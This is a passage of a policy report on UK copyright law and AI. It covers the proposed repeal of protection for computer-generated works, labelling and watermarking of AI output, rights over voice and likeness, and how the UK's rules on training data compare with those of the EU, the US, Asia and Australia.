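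However, this protection is narrower than copyright in a song or a picture. If an AI system writes and performs a song with no human author, the producer could stop others copying the recording, but after repeal another band could sing the same words and tune without permission. Film copyright is similarly limited, because an earlier ruling held that it is infringed only by copying from the film itself. Nova conceded at trial that it could not win on film copyright, since its rivals had made their own images.

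Oddly, the distinction would also treat a still picture and a short video differently. After repeal, the café owner's lighthouse picture, generated from one prompt, would have no copyright, but a five-second video of the same lighthouse would be protected as a film.

### What the consultation found

The government had asked about section 9(3) before. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) discussed an earlier consultation on whether the rule struck the right balance between encouraging and rewarding investment. The law did not change after that consultation. The options in the December 2024 consultation were to keep, clarify or remove the protection. Ministers preferred removal unless respondents produced enough evidence that the protection did good.

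Fewer than half of respondents answered these questions. Of those who answered them in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection as it was. Many feared that AI-generated material would flood the market and devalue human work. Few AI companies commented in detail.

About a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of them expected some harm, which looks inconsistent with the previous result. In their written answers they most often said removal would cause confusion and reform might be better. Some may have thought they would lose copyright in AI-assisted work. The most popular suggestion for reform was to protect AI-assisted works but not wholly AI-generated ones, and the government pointed out that removal would do essentially that.

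The argument about flooding the market is weaker than its popularity suggests. Repeal would not stop anyone generating pictures or selling them, and the café owner could still generate a lighthouse for her menus for free. Repeal would help illustrators mainly with clients who want to own the copyright in what they publish. A publisher that cannot stop a competitor using the same AI-generated cover has a reason to hire a person instead. It is unknown how many clients care enough about this to pay an illustrator.

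### The case for keeping the protection

Ong argues that the investment rationale still has value because AI now produces work that matters commercially and culturally. A company is more likely to pay for a large set of generated images if its rivals cannot copy them. The government replies that generating one more picture now costs very little, so its maker hardly needs a legal monopoly to recover the cost. It adds that the United States and China have no equivalent rule and attract more AI investment than the UK. The American comparison is useful, but the Chinese one is less so because Chinese courts have recognised copyright in some AI-generated images.

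The better argument for keeping section 9(3) is certainty. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* discusses the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz's view that the section provides certainty and that other countries should adopt similar rules. At present, a company that buys a picture may not need to know how much of it a person made, because there is probably copyright either way. After repeal, the answer would determine whether the company owned any copyright in the picture. Sellers would also have a reason to exaggerate the human contribution, and the UK has no copyright register that would require them to describe it.

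But section 9(3) can offer this certainty only if it works, which is doubtful because it conflicts with the originality requirement. Of those who answered a question about clarity, 87% said the law needed to be clearer. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* argues that removal would cause little uncertainty, because courts already extend ordinary copyright to highly automated output, so fewer and fewer works depend on the section. This argument is convincing for software like the chart program, whose developer chose how the charts would look, but less so for image generators, whose developers don't choose how any particular picture will look.

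Games and software are the hardest cases for repeal. A studio may use AI to generate thousands of textures, maps and lines of background dialogue. Repeal would also affect code that an AI agent writes without meaningful human input, because computer programs count as literary works. A studio would still own the parts its staff created, and software companies can protect unpublished code through secrecy and contracts, but neither protection helps much once a rival extracts a generated texture from a published game. One respondent warned of lost licensing income if AI made 20–30% of the output in fields such as gaming, but the government considered such figures speculative and thought the example might include AI-assisted work.

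Some respondents proposed, as a compromise, a right modelled on the one in sound recordings and lasting between two and ten years. This would remove the originality problem and give the 1980s lobbyists roughly what they first asked for, but it would also create a new monopoly that hardly anyone has shown a need for. A better first step would be to ask games studios and software firms which of their assets have no human author, and whether they have ever relied on section 9(3) in a contract or a dispute.

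### What the government has committed to

The March 2026 report found "minimal evidence" that anyone actively uses the protection or that it affects creativity and innovation. The government proposed to keep monitoring the protection and to remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value". Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial* called this one of the only areas where ministers had proposed legislative reform, while Osborne Clarke listed it among the subjects on which the government would gather more information. An article on Mondaq noted the lack of a firm commitment. Artquest, an advice service for artists, called the removal "deferred", which seems the fairest description.

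Monitoring may not reveal much, because copyright arises automatically in the UK and nobody has to declare that a work is computer-generated. Ong notes that there is no public data on how people use the section. A lack of evidence therefore supports repeal less strongly than it would if owners had to register the right.

Parliament would need to pass an Act to remove section 9(3) and the 50-year term that depends on it. Ministers would have to decide whether existing works keep the rest of their 50 years, which the March report does not address. They would also have to consider designs, because the 1988 Act was drafted with a matching definition of computer-generated designs (Hansard, 1988).

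The government announced no bill or date with the proposal, and in May 2026 it said it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation. In its October letter to Ian Murray, the Commons committee asked about most of the March programme but did not mention computer-generated works.

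## Labelling AI-generated content and protecting people's voices and faces

If Parliament ends copyright in works with no human author, people who buy a picture or a song will have a new reason to ask whether AI made it, but UK law does not require the seller to tell them. The government's March 2026 programme promised work on labels for AI-generated content and on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. Both concern what AI systems produce, so ministers could legislate on either without first settling the dispute over training.

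### How labels work, and how they fail

The simplest label is a caption such as "AI-generated" next to a video, or a notice inside it. Anyone can understand it, but it depends on the uploader's honesty, and whoever reposts the video can remove it.

Metadata can carry more detail. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and is the basis of the Content Credentials that Adobe promotes. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a record of what it did into the file and signs it cryptographically. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. This makes the record hard to forge, but uploads and screenshots remove it as easily as they remove a photographer's opt-out tag, so a missing credential proves nothing. A valid credential shows which tool made the file, but the scene may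 still be fake, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. An image generator can shift the pixels slightly in a pattern that software recognises. A language model can favour certain words according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can check whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. Watermarks survive screenshots better than metadata does. However, heavy editing or asking another model to rewrite the text can destroy them, and a short passage has too few words for a reliable count. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off.

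Detection software guesses from the content alone whether AI generated it, so it needs no cooperation from whoever made the content, but it makes mistakes. If a music service received 10,000 new tracks, 500 of them wholly AI-generated, a detector that caught 95% of the AI tracks and wrongly flagged 1% of the human recordings would flag 475 AI tracks and 95 human ones. About one flag in six would be wrong. That is tolerable if a flag only leads a member of staff to listen to the track, but not if it stops a musician's royalties. Detectors also tend to become less accurate as new AI models appear.

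In March, the UK government gave two reasons for labelling AI-generated content: to inform people's choices and to help protect them against disinformation and harmful deepfakes. Labels suit the first purpose much better, because a record company that wants listeners' trust will leave them in place, while a fraudster who clones someone's voice will not. Widespread labelling could help the fraudster a little if people assume that anything without a label is genuine.

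### The dispute over AI-assisted work

Respondents to the consultation broadly supported labelling content generated with AI. According to the UK government, many wanted rules only for wholly AI-generated content, a "more nuanced approach" to AI-assisted work, and different treatment for different media.

One musician might use AI to remove hiss from a vocal, another might have it write a drum part, and a third might type a prompt and upload the result. If all three songs carry the label "made with AI", listeners learn very little and the first musician may lose sales for no good reason. If only the third song needs a label, its maker can avoid it by recording a minor part, such as a tambourine. A label that described what the AI did, such as "AI-generated vocals", would be more useful than either approach, but the people filling in the form would have more work to do.

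UK Music argues that listeners have a right to make an informed choice, and complains that the government's work seems to focus on best practice rather than legal requirements. There is some sign that the public also wants more. Illingworth reported in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (2026) that labelling was young people's most consistent request at seven government events on children's lives online. The government's response, published in August, did not mention it. People who attend such events are not a representative sample, and ministers may have been leaving labelling to the taskforce they had promised.

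### The UK taskforce and the EU's duty

On 22 May Narayan repeated the promise of a labelling taskforce and an interim report in the autumn. UK Music says on its website that the taskforce has been established, but in October the Commons committee was still asking what progress ministers had made in setting it up. The interim report does not appear to have come out by early December.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark outputs in a form that software can read and detect, and requires those who use the systems to disclose artificially generated or manipulated content, as the law firm RPC explained in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*. The Act exempts AI that performs standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in, so the musician's recording with the hiss removed would not need a mark. It also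 relaxes the disclosure rule for deepfakes in obviously artistic or satirical works.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2027. The final code of practice on marking and labelling came out by the end of June, according to Osborne Clarke. Even with the delay, the EU would have binding rules before the UK has decided whether to adopt any. British users may benefit anyway, because a developer that builds a watermark into its model for European customers has little reason to remove it for others. The duty on those who publish deepfakes is less likely to apply to a British website with only British readers.

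### Why copyright does not cover a voice or a face

Labelling lets people know that a singer's voice is artificial, but it does not give the singer a way to object. Copyright does not help much either, because it protects works, not the people in them. In the UK government's example of a song, copyright covers the lyrics, music and recording, but not the singer's "voice or vocal characteristics". The first owner of the copyright in a photograph is usually the photographer, not the person in it. An actor who finds her face in an advertisement may therefore have no copyright to rely on, even if the advertiser copied a real photograph.

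UK law gives people no general right to control their own image. Its narrower protections developed when convincing impersonation was rare and mostly involved famous people or obvious crimes. Voice clones are now common. Warner Music and Sony Music reported several thousand unauthorised clones of their artists on streaming services, and had asked for the clones to be removed "with mixed success". *Heart on My Sleeve*, a 2023 track that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, passed nine million views and streams before it was taken down.

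### A cloned singer on a new song

A less famous singer, such as a British folk singer with three albums on a small label, has more trouble. A stranger could train a voice model on her albums, write a new song, and upload it sung in her cloned voice. The song would copy none of her words, tunes or recordings.

| Law | What it requires | Would it help her? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The track reproduces a substantial part of an existing work | Not against the track. Copying the albums to train the voice model may have infringed, if it happened in the UK, but her label probably owns that claim |
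| Performers' rights | Someone recorded her performance, or used a recording of it, without consent | Not against the track, because she never performed this song |
| Passing off | She has goodwill or a reputation, the track misleads the public, and this damages her | Perhaps, if listeners know her and think the song is hers |
| Data protection | Someone used her personal data unlawfully | Perhaps, but it gives no clear right to stop the replica |
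| Defamation | The track seriously harms her reputation | Only if, for example, the lyrics are racist and people believe she sang them |
| Intimate-image offences | Someone made or shared a sexual or intimate image of her without consent | No |

Performers' rights cover recordings of a performance but not its style. They can apply when her albums are copied for training, though performers often transfer these rights to a producer. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, as saying both that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas and that making one has probably infringed "someone's IP rights". These transfers partly explain the apparent contradiction, because the rights holder is often a studio or a record company.

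Passing off is the best of these remedies for a celebrity. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a case against a radio station that had altered a photograph to make him appear to endorse it. But no court has yet applied passing off to an AI replica, and the UK government thought lesser-known artists were unlikely to have enough of a reputation to succeed. It was also unsure whether a song labelled as AI-generated would mislead anyone. A rule requiring honest labels could therefore weaken a singer's claim even if she still lost listeners to the AI song. She could register a clip of her voice as a trade mark, but this would protect only the words in the clip.

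Data protection law applies to more people because it does not require them to be famous. A recording that identifies a singer is personal data, and she can object to its use or ask for it to be erased. The law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *Protect yourself at all times* that these rights do not provide a "clear-cut basis" for preventing a replica. Equity, the performers' union, told the government that the courts were not enforcing the law properly.

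The criminal law is strongest on sexual images. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating one, which Osborne Clarke listed among new offences in February 2026. The claim in Equity's November letter that there are currently "no protections in place" is therefore too strong, though it is close to the truth for the folk singer. Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) argued that the existing tools are insufficient even in combination.

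A new right would not solve everything. Mishcon de Reya's *When AI impersonates* (2025) points out that deepfake makers are often hard to identify and based overseas, and that platforms are often slow to remove the deepfakes. The singer would gain most if the right also required the streaming service to act on her complaint.

### Who would own the right, and for how long

The government said in March that it would consider a new digital replica or personality right. Any such right would have to deal with both deception, such as a fake clip of a politician, and lost work, such as when a cloned singer takes jobs from the real one. A clear label may solve the first problem but does very little about the second. Most disagreements about the design are about which harm the right should address.

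Equity's plan would let everyone object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. It would also give professional performers a property right, so that they could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Denmark has proposed a similar division, with one right for performers and another for the general public. It would add these rights to the part of its law that covers performers and record producers, since a face is not a creative work. The rights would therefore not strictly be copyright, although *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, described the bill as giving people copyright over their face, body and voice.

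In the United States, most states recognise a right of publicity, a property right in the commercial value of a person's identity. Tennessee extended its version to AI voice clones in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which can also make a tool's supplier liable if the tool's main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas. Some respondents in the UK wanted only users to be liable, but a singer whose voice has been cloned is less likely to find the user than the supplier.

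Some performers told the UK government that they wanted control they could never sign away, while organisations representing them commercially often wanted the right to be transferable. The performers have the better argument. A 19-year-old signing her first record contract is in no position to refuse a clause that permanently assigns her voice, and she may be unable to work if someone else owns it. A licence limited to named uses and a fixed number of years would let her earn money from a replica without that risk. California already has a similar protection in a 2024 law, which makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for her.

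If the right ended at death, families could not object to a replica of someone they had just lost, but a right lasting for generations would mostly benefit the estates of a few stars and make historical dramas harder to produce. The Danish draft would extend protection for 50 years after death, and California protects dead performers for 70. Those periods look borrowed from copyright, which exists to reward investment in new works. Ten or 20 years would be long enough to protect most close relatives and to cover most of the market for a dead singer's voice.

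### Satire, news and imitation by people

Film studios are the most prominent opponents of a new right. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, told the consultation that even a well-drafted law "risks inadvertently chilling the fundamental right to freedom of expression", including parody. Producers in film and television generally thought existing law would be enough if enforced. They also have a commercial interest in replicas, which let them make an actor look younger or fill a stadium with an artificial crowd.

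Technology companies mostly asked for restraint. Anthropic wanted rules that avoid "overbreadth", and some firms suggested first studying how complaints fare under privacy, online safety and criminal law. In America, free-expression groups have opposed a similar proposal, the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would create a national right over replicas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects partly because platforms that fear liability would remove lawful parody along with the fakes. This objection is serious, but it applies more to how platforms would enforce a right than to the right itself, since lawmakers could let uploaders contest a removal and penalise false complaints.

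Exemptions for news and satire are fairly easy to agree on in principle. A broadcaster has to be able to play a fake clip of a minister to expose it. The satire exemption is harder to apply, because anyone who makes a deceptive political video can later call it a joke. One workable test is whether an ordinary viewer would think the clip was real. That test should not apply to commercial uses, because an advertiser could then copy the folk singer's voice and avoid the rules by adding a caption.

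The scope of the right matters as much as its exemptions. In its letter, Equity asks for rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness", according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Human impressionists copy those things too, so the law would need to be limited to realistic replicas made by technology. Some authors and photographers want to go further and stop AI from working "in the style of" a named artist. That is a different problem, because a style does not identify a person the way a face does, and new artists have always learned from other people's styles.

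Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed an even broader measure in September 2026. She said in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* that her bill would ban creating a person's "digital twin" without explicit consent. The definition covers both deepfakes and the profiles that technology companies build to predict people's behaviour. Backbench bills of this type rarely become law, and this one would regulate much of online advertising as well as voice cloning.

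### The missing consultation

Performers have also tried to get protection by contract. Equity's members had until 30 November to vote on an agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, that includes terms on digital replicas. Inquisitr reported that the union had failed to win safeguards on deleting the replicas. The agreement would also bind only the producers who sign it, not the stranger who cloned the folk singer's voice.

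The government's consultation on replicas, due in summer 2026, had not opened by 30 November. By that evening, more than 6,000 people had signed Equity's letter to Nandy, according to *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026). The culture department now says the consultation will begin before the end of the year, Inquisitr reported.

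## How the UK position compares with the EU, the United States, Asia and Australia

A company that wants to train a commercial chatbot on a news article anyone can read online needs the publisher's permission to copy it in the UK or Australia. It usually does not need permission in Japan or Singapore, and in the EU it needs permission only if the publisher has opted out. In the United States, it needs permission unless the copying is fair use, which courts judge case by case. India has proposed allowing the copying in return for a compulsory fee.

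In March 2026 the UK government wrote that training on publicly available works without a licence was "lawful (or argued to be lawful)" under certain conditions in the United States, the EU and Japan. It expected this to draw some model development to those places. The words in brackets matter because developers' legal position in both the EU and the United States is less secure than British debate often assumes.

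### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, as the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, explained in an opinion on generative AI. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and right holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the right holder has reserved the right to mine them. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable.

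Lawmakers agreed both exceptions before ChatGPT and similar generative AI tools were released publicly. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and trends. Developers say that training a language model fits this definition, but many right holders say that lawmakers never had in mind a model that writes its own articles.

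In the German case Kneschke v LAION, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit organisation whose dataset Stability AI used. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its caption. The agency's terms banned automated programs, but in ordinary English rather than code. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested that a reservation of rights in ordinary language could count as machine-readable if software could detect it.

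Hamburg's appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but rejected that suggestion. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the judges held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not merely detect it, and that Kneschke had not shown this was possible in 2021. They limited their reasoning to the steps before training. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over memorised lyrics considered a trained model and found that the exception did not cover memorisation.

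A newspaper with readers in Germany would therefore be unwise to rely on its terms and conditions alone. But a court could reach a different answer about a more recent crawler, because software in 2026 reads ordinary English far better than it did in 2021.

### The Gemini case

Like Company v Google (C-250/25) is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that Google's chatbot had reproduced them in its answers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025 and the Court of Justice held a hearing in March 2026.

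On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the Court of Justice of the European Union his opinion, which the judges are free to reject. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thought the Court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. In case the judges disagreed, he added that the Article 4 exception generally permits the training of language models on protected works.

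He also concluded that the three-step test, the treaty limit on copyright exceptions, does not call for a narrower reading of Article 4. This weakens the British Copyright Council's argument that option 3, the UK's version of the same exception, would fail the test. It does not defeat the argument, because Szpunar (2026) warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

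Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the permission to train would apply only if developers avoided obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and respected machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt. Szpunar apparently thought that even website terms could be enough to opt out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, a position more generous to publishers than the Hamburg appeal ruling.

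Most of the opinion concerns what happens after training, when a chatbot fetches an article and answers from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives two situations in which Szpunar would find that the chatbot had reproduced the article in a way that needs the publisher's consent:

- the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall or an effective block on scraping;
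- the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

Repeating the facts would remain free. The provider would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them.

Like Company's own example may fail this test because an invented story copies little of the publisher's wording. Its website had reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide and mentioned environmental concerns. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that none of this was in the article.

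Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented Szpunar's opinion as a defeat for Google. Rijo's view that it partly favours each side is more accurate. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license any article they leave open, but he supported the company on training, which probably matters more to most developers.

British publishers could not bring the same claim in the UK. Like Company relied on a right for press publishers in Article 15 of the directive rather than on copyright, and the UK left the EU without adopting that right. A British newspaper would have to show that the chatbot had copied a substantial part of the article.

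Critics have attacked the opinion's economics more than its law. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The main one is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which he says no competition authority has found. The British regulator's intervention against Google supports him, because its starting point was that publishers could not refuse AI summaries without leaving search. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* cautioned the judges against a rash decision and warned of a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service while creators still lack consent and a fair share of revenue.

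Hannes Snellman expects the judgment in 2027. But if the Court accepts Szpunar's advice in full, it will decide only what chatbots may do with retrieved articles, and national courts will still disagree about training.

### The EU's reach abroad and the review of its rules

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever they trained the model. *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (Preiss, 2025) describes the resulting conflict between copyright law, which covers copying inside the EU, and the Act, which tries to apply copyright standards to copying elsewhere. It reports on *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a study for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank.

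A regulator can still fine a company for lacking a proper policy, even if a publisher cannot sue over the copying. This could help British newspapers too, because a developer whose crawlers obey reservations so that it can sell its model in the EU has little reason to ignore the same signal on a British site.

The directive required the European Commission to review it no earlier than June 2026. One question is whether to make particular opt-out methods compulsory. In *Copyright & AI*, written for the technology lobby's Disruptive Competition Project, Wham (2026) argued that mandating ineffective methods would make AI development harder and more expensive, and preferred international standards. The European Copyright Society wanted the Commission to also consider ways of paying creators.

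*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) calls the EU's opt-out a balanced approach, provided that the law makes clear which rights reservations are valid. Meta paid for the study, which was done for the Lisbon Council. More usefully, the study argues that no rule can give the creative and AI industries everything they want. The UK government faced the same problem with its 2024 objectives of control for rights holders and access for AI developers.

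### Fair use in the United States

US law has no exception written for AI training. A developer that copies without permission can argue fair use, and a judge then weighs four factors. For a news article, they work roughly as follows:

1. Purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the developer, while a "transformative" use, one that does something new with the work, counts in its favour.
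2. Nature of the work. Copying factual journalism is easier to defend than copying a novel.
3. Amount used. Training takes the whole article, but judges may accept that if the purpose requires it.
4. Effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Judges disagree most about this one.

Three trial judges applied these factors to AI training in 2025. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to build a competing search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and highly transformative. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had not produced evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing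 works.

The judges also disagreed about lost licence fees. Bibas counted harm to the potential market for AI training data against Ross. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees, partly because the argument is circular, since a right holder can lose them only if the law already entitles it to charge. The three-step test raises the same problem. A newspaper that sells training licences would much prefer Bibas's approach, but his case involved a direct competitor and a tool that did not generate text.

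The Third Circuit, an appeal court in Philadelphia, heard Ross's appeal in December 2025. Its rulings bind federal trial judges in only three states and the US Virgin Islands, and another appeal court may disagree. The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI training. The nearest parallel to the article in this example is The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023.

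Anthropic's settlement with authors concerned its downloading of pirated books, although it is often cited as proof that developers must pay for training. Alsup had already held that fair use covered the training and the scanning of printed books Anthropic had bought, but not the downloading of more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Facing a class action over those downloads, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, before legal fees.

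The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. It released claims over past conduct only, did not cover the models' outputs and gave no licence for future training. Because the parties settled, no appeal court reviewed Alsup's ruling on fair use, and neither that ruling nor the settlement binds other judges. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so it excluded British authors whose publishers had not registered their books by then.

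The settlement is of little use to publishers of free news, because their articles can be copied from the open web without using a pirate library. It does show that copying from a pirate source can be expensive. A novelist whose book is in a pirate library has a stronger claim under American law than a journalist whose article is on an open website, though both may object equally to the training.

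The News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, still maintained in an October 2026 joint letter that the United States does not allow "unfettered use" of copyright content for training. That is fair, although the two June rulings favoured developers more than the letter implies.

### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan has the best-known broad exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019. It allows people to use a work in any way necessary when their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. Analysing an article for statistical patterns, unlike reading it, does not count as enjoyment, even when done for profit, so a company can normally train on it without permission or payment.

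One of the two main limits on Japan's exception is that it does not apply if the developer also intends people to enjoy the expression in the copied works. In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of further training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its training data. The same limit would apply to a chatbot that retrieves articles in order to repeat their wording. Three Japanese newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity over that kind of use in 2025.

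The other limit protects right holders from unreasonable harm. If a newspaper sells its archive as a database for analysis, a developer that copies the database without paying damages an existing market. The agency thought the limit might also apply when a developer bypasses a robots.txt block on a site whose owner is likely to sell the content as such a database. The guidance does not bind judges, but it gives Japanese publishers more control than the phrase "no opt-out" suggests.

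Singapore's 2021 exception for "computational data analysis" gives rights holders less control than EU law does. It allows copying, including for commercial training, to extract information from works or to use them as examples that improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access, so it cannot bypass a paywall, and must not use the copies for any other purpose. It may share them only to let others verify results or to collaborate on research. Contracts cannot override the exception, so a developer in Singapore can ignore a newspaper's terms of use that prohibit training on its open articles. In the EU, the same terms might count as a reservation of rights.

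In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department published a working paper that proposed letting every developer train on any work it had accessed lawfully. Right holders could not refuse. In return, developers that sell AI systems would pay a share of their worldwide revenue to a single collecting body, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. The body would divide the money among right holders, including those outside any collecting society.

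A small newspaper would not have to find out who had used its articles, but someone would still have to decide how much of the pool should go to news. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and wanted a data mining exception instead.

The plan was still a proposal when the UK government discussed it in March 2026. Existing Indian law on training is in dispute, because the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024.

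### Australia's second thoughts

On 26 October 2025, Australia refused to introduce a data mining exception, which made it look like the clearest example of a government siding with right holders. At the same time, it kept other options open by asking an advisory group to consider a paid collective licensing system.

Pressure on that decision grew in 2026. In July, Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reported that AI companies including Anthropic were linking billions of dollars of data centre investment to permission to train on Australian work, and that the governing Labor party was split. In September, journalists obtained details of the options the government was discussing, which included allowing training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

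The News/Media Alliance letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese lists the reported options. One would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with right holders. Another is a form of extended collective licensing, which would let a body license works whose owners had not joined it. In October, *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs. According to *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (EconoTimes, 2026), the models would let right holders block training through digital protections.

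The letter's signatories were only partly right to call the proposals a broad exception "in all but name". If developers had to pay into a fund, right holders would receive payments that neither option 2 nor option 3 in the UK offered them. But the plan would reverse the default. An Australian photographer would have to act to keep her pictures out of training, and she would face the same technical problems as a British photographer.

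British creators noticed the resemblance, and all 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter to the Australian Government on 22 October opposing an opt-out (Creators' Rights Alliance, *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). In the United States, *A Global Phenomenon Part II* (Kim, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a right holders' group, discussed the Australian dispute on 19 November.

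None of these options seems to have become law. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (21 November 2026) describes "Not theirs to take", a campaign by the music rights body APRA that was still collecting signatures and asking people to write to their MPs. On that evidence, a developer in Australia still needs permission, but the October 2025 refusal no longer reliably indicates what the government will do next.

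### The same article in seven systems

The table shows what would apply to commercial training on one openly available news article, if the copying took place in each country.

| Place | Permission | Opt-out | Payment | Disclosure of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Needed | Unnecessary, because copying needs consent | Agreed in the licence | No duty |
| EU | Needed only after an opt-out, if Article 4 covers training | Yes, machine-readable | None unless the publisher opts out and sells a licence | Public summary |
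| United States | Not needed if the use is fair | No general legal right | None if the use is fair | No national duty; California requires a summary |
| Japan | Usually not needed | None as such, but blocking may help the publisher | None | No duty |
| Singapore | Not needed with lawful access | None, and contracts cannot create one | None | No duty |
| India (proposal) | Not needed with lawful access | None | Share of the developer's revenue | Summary of the datasets |
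| Australia | Needed; under review | Unnecessary now; officials have considered one | Agreed in the licence; officials have considered a fund | No duty |

### Whether the UK is unusually strict

The technology industry is right that the UK is stricter than the EU, Japan and Singapore about commercial training on open web pages. A start-up in Dublin can fine-tune a model on a local paper's website if the paper has not opted out, but a competitor in Leeds needs a licence to do the same. The UK is probably stricter than the United States too, although a newspaper with good evidence of lost sales might still win a copyright case there.

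The difference between the UK and the EU is smaller for the articles that developers most want. Many British news publishers already block the main AI crawlers. If a publisher has validly reserved its rights, a developer needs a licence in the EU as well as in the UK. Adopting the EU's rule would mainly let developers use, without a licence, the work of owners who do not or cannot opt out.

UK law is also fairly lenient towards companies that train elsewhere. They do not have to disclose their sources in the UK, and under the High Court's ruling in Getty's case they can import a model that contains no copies of the works it was trained on. The EU permits more training than the UK but requires more of companies that sell the finished model. An American company that supplies chatbots to both markets therefore has to do less for its British customers than for its European ones. The UK's limits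 on training fall mostly on British firms that adapt models at home. This is a good argument for reform, though not quite the one that the largest developers make.

### How far foreign courts will decide what UK law is worth

The claim that foreign outcomes matter most is largely correct for foundation models. If copying a British newspaper's website in Virginia is fair use, the publisher's right to refuse it in London earns little from American developers. The publisher may be able to sue in the US if judges there reject fair use. Owners of foreign works do not need to register them in the US before suing, although registering late can rule out the large statutory damages that pushed Anthropic to settle.

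Courts abroad may never reach one clear outcome. In the United States, fair use depends on how a developer obtained each copy, what its product does and what evidence the right holder brings. A final ruling about a legal search tool would leave room for argument about news chatbots, and companies can settle the riskiest cases before an appeal court hears them. The EU's Court of Justice may decline to answer the questions about AI training before it. If ministers wait until foreign law is settled, they could wait many years.

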